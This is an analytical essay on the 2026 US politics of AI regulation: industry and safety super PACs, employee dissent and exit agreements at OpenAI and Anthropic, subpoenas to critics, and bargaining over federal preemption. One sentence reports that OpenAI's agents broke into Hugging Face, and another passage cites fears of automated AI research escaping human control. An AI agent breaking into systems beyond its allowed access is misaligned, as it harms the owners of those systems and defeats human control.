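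Where one party is sure to win in November, the primary decides who takes the seat, and both networks spent most of their money on primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, CNBC reported. Only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, despite $1.4 million of help. In *What the first AI elections tell us*, Irwin observed that Public First chose candidates it liked and tried to tip close races, while Leading the Future backed likely winners. Supporting a likely winner can still make sense, because she will have a vote in Congress and may remember who helped her.

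Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. He and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed think this was because the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future says primaries are better value, because early money makes candidates known and can shape their views on AI. Public First held the popular position, yet Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that it also largely withdrew from general elections, so the industry's unpopularity can't be the whole explanation.

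Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. But Republicans did badly across the country, and several of Public First's Republicans lost too, so voters may have rejected these candidates because they were turning against Trump's party, whatever they knew about AI.

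The exit polls suggest that AI mattered more to voters in November than in June, but they don't show how much. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of local disruption or electricity bills, and voters did not have to choose between issues. When pollsters asked for the top issue, most voters named the economy, and the state of democracy came second, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

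### Whether the spending deterred legislators

Leading the Future says it supports politicians who will pass a national framework for AI, but others describe its campaign against Bores as a warning. Kovacevich, whose trade group opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, said such spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Bores warned before the primary that the campaign would deter other lawmakers, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

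The positions that politicians took after the spending are the best available evidence.

| Politician | Leading the Future's role | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Byron Donalds, Republican governor-elect of Florida | Over $2 million in his support | Supported state AI rules that its funders oppose |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat elected in Utah | One of its top beneficiaries | Wants "federal guardrails" so that AI develops carefully and transparently |
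| Jimmy Panetta, Democrat of California | Nearly $600,000 in his support | Has concerns about AI, but wants a federal law that preserves innovation |
| Micah Lasher, Democrat elected in New York | Attacked his main rival | Promised to support a halt to data-centre construction, and limits on government use of AI |

Only Donalds clearly went against the network's wishes. Governors also have their own reason to defend state laws, as 17 Republican governors did during the fight over the moratorium. McAdams's federal guardrails are compatible with what Leading the Future says it wants, so his position will be hard to judge until he has to vote on preemption. Rogelberg's claim that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores goes too far. The promises Transformer lists concern data centres, surveillance, civil rights and wage insurance, and none would require a developer to test a frontier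 model.

Other evidence counts against the idea that the industry's spending deters politicians from regulating AI. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act but still signed it, a month after Leading the Future entered the race against its author. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who made that record central to his campaign. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024, was elected to the Senate again after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

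All of these people spoke publicly. A legislator who quietly drops a bill after watching the Manhattan race has no reason to announce it, so a list of public positions understates deterrence. A better test would compare how many AI bills similar legislators introduced before and after the attack on Bores, though it would still miss bills that sponsors weakened before introducing them.

Leading the Future also doesn't need to frighten most of Congress, because 41 senators can block a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A legislator who is merely willing to talk to the network may help it win an exemption. The network still had $34 million in late October and says it will spend again in 2028.

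But the attack on Bores also had drawbacks for its backers. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, a surge that its organisers attributed to the backlash, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said in October that he would not donate again.

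### Relying on an AI company's money

After his victory, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He treated Public First as Anthropic's instrument and Leading the Future as OpenAI's. This is awkward for safety advocates, who have long argued that companies should not write their own rules. If their largest known donor is a frontier developer, they may hesitate to support a bill that would hurt it, and even if they don't, voters may not believe them.

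Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action came from Anthropic, but the share was probably lower. The nonprofit had already raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. Anthropic's gift of another $20 million in July would have brought the total to at least $100 million and the company's share to at most 40%.

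Anthropic's main reply is that the rules it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. It wants transparency rules to apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. In July, it also asked for independent evaluation, civil penalties and, eventually, a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. A company that wanted only favourable treatment would be unlikely to support giving governments the power to block its own models.

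The reply is less convincing on export controls for advanced chips, which Anthropic and Public First Action also favour. These controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. There may be good security reasons for them, but they are also the kind of restriction that Yandle's bootleggers would support.

The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections also offers limited reassurance, because Public First Action can spend the gifts on staff, polling and issue advertising and save other donors' money for campaigns. The gifts may even increase the amount that tax rules let it spend on elections. A nonprofit of this type must usually keep political activity below half of its spending, so $40 million of education work would leave room for nearly as much election spending.

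Anonymous donors help pay for Public First's campaigns, which Transformer called ironic for a group that demands transparency from AI companies. Transformer also noted that Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors. Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes. It routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly to Public First's super PAC, said the group's use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending.

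His answer points to the strongest argument for accepting the money, which is that advocates who refused it would have had far less to spend against Leading the Future's $125 million. Advocates can raise money without Anthropic, as Guardrails Alliance did from unions and progressives, but its known spending was a small fraction of Public First's. Advocates could reduce their dependence without giving up the money by naming all their donors and capping any one company's share. The hardest test of Public First's independence would be a bill that it considers good for safety but Anthropic opposes. The 2026 elections did not provide that test because the two organizations wanted much the same things.

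## What AI company employees and outside critics risk and gain by speaking

Legislators who want advice on AI have to choose among witnesses who each have something to gain or lose, and Anthropic's gifts to Public First are one example of this problem. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and most of the people who are free to criticise those companies never see a model before its release.

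| | Access to information | Access to decision-makers | Money at stake | Legal exposure | Why an audience might discount them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Direct, up to heads of government | Large shareholdings and the company's valuation | Liable if they mislead investors, but with company lawyers to defend them | They gain from rules that suit the company and from looking responsible |
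| Current employees | Detailed in their own area, patchy elsewhere | Some influence over executives, little over politicians | Salary and shares they have not yet earned | Dismissal, and lawsuits over confidential information | They may protect their jobs, or believe too readily in their employer |
| Former employees | Detailed, but soon out of date | Journalists and legislators often listen | Shares they kept, and future jobs in the industry | Confidentiality duties, and any exit agreement they signed | They may hold a grudge, old shares or a job with a rival |
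| Outside critics | Published material, leaks, and tests that companies permit | Mostly through allies | Grants, donations and sometimes book sales | Subpoenas and defamation suits | Donors and audiences may reward alarm |

Executives can reach politicians most easily. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. OpenAI can also hire people with connections. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company's three new state policy specialists included Jessica Schumer, who had worked in the Obama administration and is the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

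Company shares give both current and former employees a financial reason to be careful about what they say. Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, after a period of work. Suppose a former researcher owns $3 million of her old employer's shares and supports a law that would cut the company's value by 10%. If the law passes, she loses $300,000, so she is endorsing it against her own financial interest. If she says nothing, nobody can tell whether she has no concerns or is protecting her savings.

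### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI used former employees' vested shares to discourage them from criticising it. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned that month and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, found that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which is likely one reason few earlier leavers had been as blunt as Leike.

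Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had dropped the clause and begun releasing former employees from their promises.

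The threat may have worked even if, as Altman said, the company never carried it out. Employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that the company wouldn't act on it. Legislators also could not have known that former employees had signed such promises, so they could easily have mistaken the employees' silence for approval.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

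"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism of risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. It also asked them not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies can fairly object to the last request, because an employee could misjudge the danger and publish something useful to an attacker or a competitor. SB 53 later gave some employees in California legal protection, but for reports made through official channels rather than to the public.

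### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Outside critics have no shares to lose, but a company can make their work expensive. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, with a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) from OpenAI. Encode was then sponsoring SB 53, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had asked for Encode's private communications about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure.

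OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop that plan. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking the groups about Musk's money. Musk was OpenAI's competitor and its opponent in court, and years earlier he had helped fund at least one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute. If he had been secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI, the court and the public would have had good reason to know. But Encode could have answered a question about Musk's money without handing over its conversations with legislators about a transparency bill. The explanation also doesn't show why OpenAI needed to see messages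 from former employees. If former employees expect OpenAI's lawyers to read what they tell a nonprofit, some of them will stop talking to it.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the affair "doesn't seem great", after saying that the remark was possibly a risk to his whole career. He was still at the company nine months later, but his worry suggests that other employees who agreed with him could have had reason to keep quiet.

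### A letter that the employers endorsed

By July 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies were willing to sign a public statement. One version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 of them, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They feared that AI systems might soon do so much AI research that progress would be too fast for people to understand or control the results.

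The request depends on the argument that competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes a comment by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that it is in the interest of individual companies and countries "to push the accelerator all the way down", even when humanity would be better off if they didn't. A rule that slowed every developer would remove much of this pressure.

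Unlike the signatories of 2024, these employees were not in conflict with their employers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among the signatories. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI agreeing with the idea of potentially pacing development and Anthropic welcoming the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. Most OpenAI and Anthropic employees could therefore sign without much fear for their jobs.

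This makes the letter weak evidence of personal courage, but it can still be good evidence of what the signatories believe, because a slowdown would delay products that many of them hope will make them rich. But the letter set no date or threshold for a slowdown and placed no duty on any company. Achiam signed although he did not know what form the tools should take and worried that governance might become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

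The letter's mild wording was probably deliberate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), praised the organisers for separating preparation from a decision to slow down now, and for not describing the full danger, because both choices let more people sign. He also wrote that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. The letter is better evidence of that expectation than of terror, since Achiam and Sawyer expressed doubts about the remedy rather than terror. It also can't show what the thousands of employees who did not sign believe.

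### How OpenAI's staff pushed back on its president's politics

OpenAI employees challenged their leadership over Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman and his wife Anna helped fund and that spent heavily against Alex Bores. The company itself had stayed out of such spending, and in February 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff that it would not give to super PACs or similar nonprofits. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

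This did not satisfy everyone. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon previewed a blog post on the subject for staff on 1 June. In the post, OpenAI said that it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. Jain said that staff could now show the post to people working in Congress.

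On 11 June, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts that The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September. Brockman wrote it twelve days before the primary, although NDTV Profit places his withdrawal after the Bores race. The employees' earlier complaints were therefore about the campaign against Bores and the super PAC's other activities, not about Bores's later defeat.

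The employees' effect is harder to judge. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the payment was already late when the employees confronted Lehane. Brockman may have had doubts before then, and their anger may only have settled the matter. He also did not rule out giving again. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in claiming a victory.

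Employees may also have changed company policy. Some at OpenAI had complained about the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, then endorsed SB 315 too. The super PAC itself endorsed New York's RAISE Act while still trying to defeat the act's sponsor. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's staff had some influence, though public criticism of the first bill could also explain the change.

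Accounts differ on how separate OpenAI was from the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or its affiliates. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane had advised on the network's creation but was no longer involved. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose money could have reached him through the super PAC. Even so, if a senior figure in the network saw OpenAI as a backer, a legislator might easily have done so too.

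Some employees backed their objections with money. Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, summarising a report in Wired, says that seven current OpenAI employees and one former employee gave to Guardrails Alliance. Almost all of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. He said he had come to worry that his safety research would go to waste without rules that hold companies responsible. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's largest employee donors also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. At Anthropic, staff and executives gave to the same side.

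These employees probably had unusual bargaining power, because experienced researchers are scarce and a rival that shares their politics would be glad to hire them. The company could more easily have ignored a customer-support worker who objected to the president's donations.

### The researcher who left before his shares vested

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

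Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there must stay for six before any shares vest. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up both the stock and any reason to promote the company's valuation. Earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically left after their shares vested. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Strict limits on AI development would probably reduce their value, so his remaining stake makes him more credible on this subject.

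Someone who makes a sacrifice of this kind is sincere but may still be wrong. "Whistleblower" is a misleading word for Coxon, because he revealed no particular misconduct and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what companies would do as the race became more intense, a prediction anyone outside the companies could have made from public information.

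Coxon could add testimony about conversations outsiders don't hear. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply may be stronger evidence than the resignation because he was criticising his employer's readiness while still working there.

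### When companies ask for regulation

Critics of the industry disagree about what regulatory capture looks like in AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but they can't measure how often capture happens.

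Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use their own safety work, such as evaluations and benchmarks, to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. A regulator with few technical staff may adopt a company's test because no other exists. Even a useful test can leave out whatever the company would fail.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He accused the company of wanting strict rules because they would hurt its smaller rivals, and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he said were harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exemptions for small developers.

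SB 53's revenue threshold spares nearly all start-ups, which supports Amodei on this point. Sacks also had his own interests as a technology investor, although that doesn't make him wrong. Yew and Judge's argument fits the record better, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when it already met the bill's main demands. Such a law benefits the company by imposing the same costs on competitors, and can benefit it further by making stricter demands look unnecessary. The public can also gain if the company's practices are good.

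A company's request for regulation is more convincing when it names a bill, comes before the outcome is settled, and supports rules that would force the company to do something it is not already doing. The request is also more convincing when the company's money supports the same policy as its statements.

#### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports, and it asked Congress to act before adjourning in December. It also endorsed four California bills. The company said it had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national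 AI safety rules*).

OpenAI was asking for more than the transparency law Newsom had signed a year earlier. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that it named no federal bill and left others to decide the capability thresholds and the assessors' powers. Those details would determine how much the rules cost OpenAI. The California legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed two the same day. OpenAI could still encourage him to sign the other two, but it could no longer help them through a committee.

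OpenAI also had reasons to ask for rules at that time, whatever it privately believed. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might prefer one predictable national law to a series of state laws passed in anger. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters in October that some industry leaders wanted to "pay lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public thought. Leading the Future was still spending the Brockmans' first $25 million, and the candidates it supported included Andy Barr of Kentucky, who wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

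NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that critics close to the White House made Sacks's argument against OpenAI too, saying it wanted rules to protect its dominance. Yet OpenAI proposed to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and to leave open models unrestricted. If Congress followed that advice, most of OpenAI's smaller competitors would have no new duties. It is more plausible that OpenAI hoped to shape a law it could no longer prevent. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company later went further and backed a specific measure that would require third-party reviews of AI models. Because the measure is specific, legislators can hold OpenAI to its support.

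#### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

Anthropic had supported regulation for longer, but in February 2026 it weakened one of its own promises. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Twelve days earlier, the company had announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action.

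Anthropic's supporters can defend the change by arguing, as the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories did five months later, that if one developer stops alone, less careful developers take the lead and the world is no safer. On this view, the broken promise shows why a law is needed, because a law would bind competitors too.

But the original promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company. Every frontier developer has close competitors, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may never take effect. Critics can fairly conclude that Anthropic might also drop its other voluntary promises when keeping them would hurt the company. They can also ask why it made an unconditional promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

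Both readings can be true, and both give legislators a reason to prefer enforceable rules to any company's promises. They have different implications for whether legislators should trust Anthropic's advice on what those rules should be. Its July 2026 request for governments to have a way to slow or block dangerous releases is a reason to trust it, since such a power would restore some of the restraint Anthropic had given up. However, Anthropic would give up nothing by making the request unless a government acted on it.

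### What outside critics stand to gain

Critics without company shares depend on other people's money, and in AI safety much of it comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper.

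A large gift can make a group independent of companies and other donors, as Buterin's did. But if one foundation funds several groups, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and each has a reason to avoid positions the foundation dislikes. Staff can usually guess which projects will receive another grant, so the foundation does not need to give orders.

Some of the money for outside groups now comes from AI company employees. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 to a super PAC that opposes one funded by his own company's president. When Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, many more employees will have fortunes to give away. Funding for groups that campaign for regulation could then depend on the value of the companies they want to regulate, even if the companies give them nothing.

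Critics also compete for attention, and alarming claims attract it. Coxon was unknown to the public until a post about human extinction reached more people than most legislators ever will. An organisation that publishes a careful paper on incident reporting cannot expect a comparable audience or the donations that might follow. A prediction of catastrophe by 2030 also can't be tested for years, and in the meantime the person who made it can say that the danger is growing. Such predictions may be true, but their popularity is weak evidence of their accuracy, and legislators should ask critics what evidence would change their minds.

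The opposite bias exists too, since groups that dismiss the danger can draw on investors' money. These groups also sometimes hide who is speaking. In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts that the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed.

Critics who want better information often need the companies' cooperation, which can limit what they say. In January 2025, the research institute Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of mathematical ability, and that a contract had barred the institute from saying so sooner. Epoch AI could produce a better test with the money, but people who relied on the results did not know that OpenAI, whose models would be ranked, had paid for it.

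Encode faced a milder version of the choice. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode in 2025, and the next year Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Encode gained far more authority than it had alone by accepting a text that OpenAI's chief scientist could sign, but it could not then use the signatures against any particular company.

### How disclosures and outside pressure reinforce each other

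Insiders have often needed outsiders' help for their information to have an effect. Employees who signed OpenAI's exit agreements could not mention them, so the practice stayed hidden until a journalist with documents made it public, and former employees who were willing to talk made the story credible. In June 2025, two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, gathered former employees' complaints and public records into a collection called the OpenAI Files. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, describes its account of safety failures and doubts about Altman's leadership. Few of the complaints were new, but legislators could now find them in one place.

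Private memos may take years to come out. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an article based partly on documents that senior staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, compiled while they worked at OpenAI. The New Yorker's reporters called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded competing companies, so readers had to allow for rivalry, but they wrote the documents before they had those companies to promote.

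Outside pressure has helped insiders too. Brockman's donation had been a private matter, but the campaign against Bores meant OpenAI employees had to explain it to friends and congressional staff. They could then complain to Lehane that the donation was harming the company, which executives find easier to accept than an accusation of bad faith. Employees who disagreed with Brockman could also donate to Guardrails Alliance. His decision can't be credited solely to the outside campaign or to the staff's objections, because each made the other more effective.

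Brockman's apology reached the public because someone leaked his Slack message. But if executives expect every internal discussion to appear in a newspaper, they may stop holding such discussions, and employees would lose the forum where they had challenged Brockman. Employees who leak also take most of the risk, and SB 53 does not protect those who go to a journalist.

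## Bargaining over a national law in 2026

Members of Congress had been negotiating over national safety rules for months when OpenAI asked for them in September 2026. AI companies wanted one national law in place of many state ones. Safety advocates wanted binding duties and feared losing the state laws they had already won, and each side had enough allies to block the other's demands.

### A Republican bill that the White House called "unfixable"

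Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google sales manager, wrote HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, they would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

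A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

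Fiefia was well placed to persuade other Republicans because he shared their party and knew the industry from the inside. Opponents could not easily call him a Democrat who wanted to punish technology companies. The committee's vote is consistent with this. But the president's staff were Republicans too, and state senators had more reason to fear displeasing them than displeasing a first-term representative. The letter could protect Utah's senators if they opposed the bill, much as Nancy Pelosi's opposition had protected Newsom when he vetoed a fellow Democrat's bill. Senators may also have had their own objections, so the letter was not necessarily decisive.

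When the White House called HB 286 unfixable, it also discouraged the kind of amendments that had won Anthropic's support in California. The bill combined the concerns of parents' groups and safety organisations, which California had addressed in separate bills. A negotiation might have shown which group's concerns legislators would drop first.

On 23 June, the day Alex Bores lost in Manhattan, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. A Republican can therefore defy the White House on AI and still win easily among Republican voters, at least in one Utah district. For advocates, the win is mainly useful for reassuring the next Republican who considers sponsoring a safety bill. It came too late to help HB 286, which had died months earlier, and it doesn't show that voters supported the bill or had heard of it. Fiefia had also written a law that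 lets people move their data between social networks, and voters may have had reasons to reject McCay.

### What each side could withhold

The White House could press a state legislature to drop a bill, but neither the failed moratorium of 2025 nor Executive Order 14365 had overridden any state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC, led by the lawyer Alan Butler, contested each attempt to override state laws without Congress. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation "impliedly preempted" laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

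Pressure from Washington may have led Colorado to change its law anyway, though the state may have had other reasons. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version, which relies on notices, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Industry lobbying failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

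Supporters of preemption needed an act of Congress, and because of the Senate's 60-vote rule, they needed Democratic votes. Few Democrats would vote to override state laws without getting something in return. Safety advocates could block preemption, but they could not pass binding duties without Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature. The natural bargain was to exchange national duties for preemption, so the two sides argued over how strong the duties should be and how much authority the states should lose.

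On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that offered advocates little. Its aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

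Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June. Obernolte had said in 2025 that Congress could not replace state laws with nothing. The draft contained duties much like California's, along with outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that companies would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

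In return, the bill would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

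The draft split both industry and Democrats. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported it, while the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to preemption. Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Three Democrats, including Trahan, backed it, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

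Safety organisations liked parts of the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI bought advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, asked her on 17 June to reconsider.

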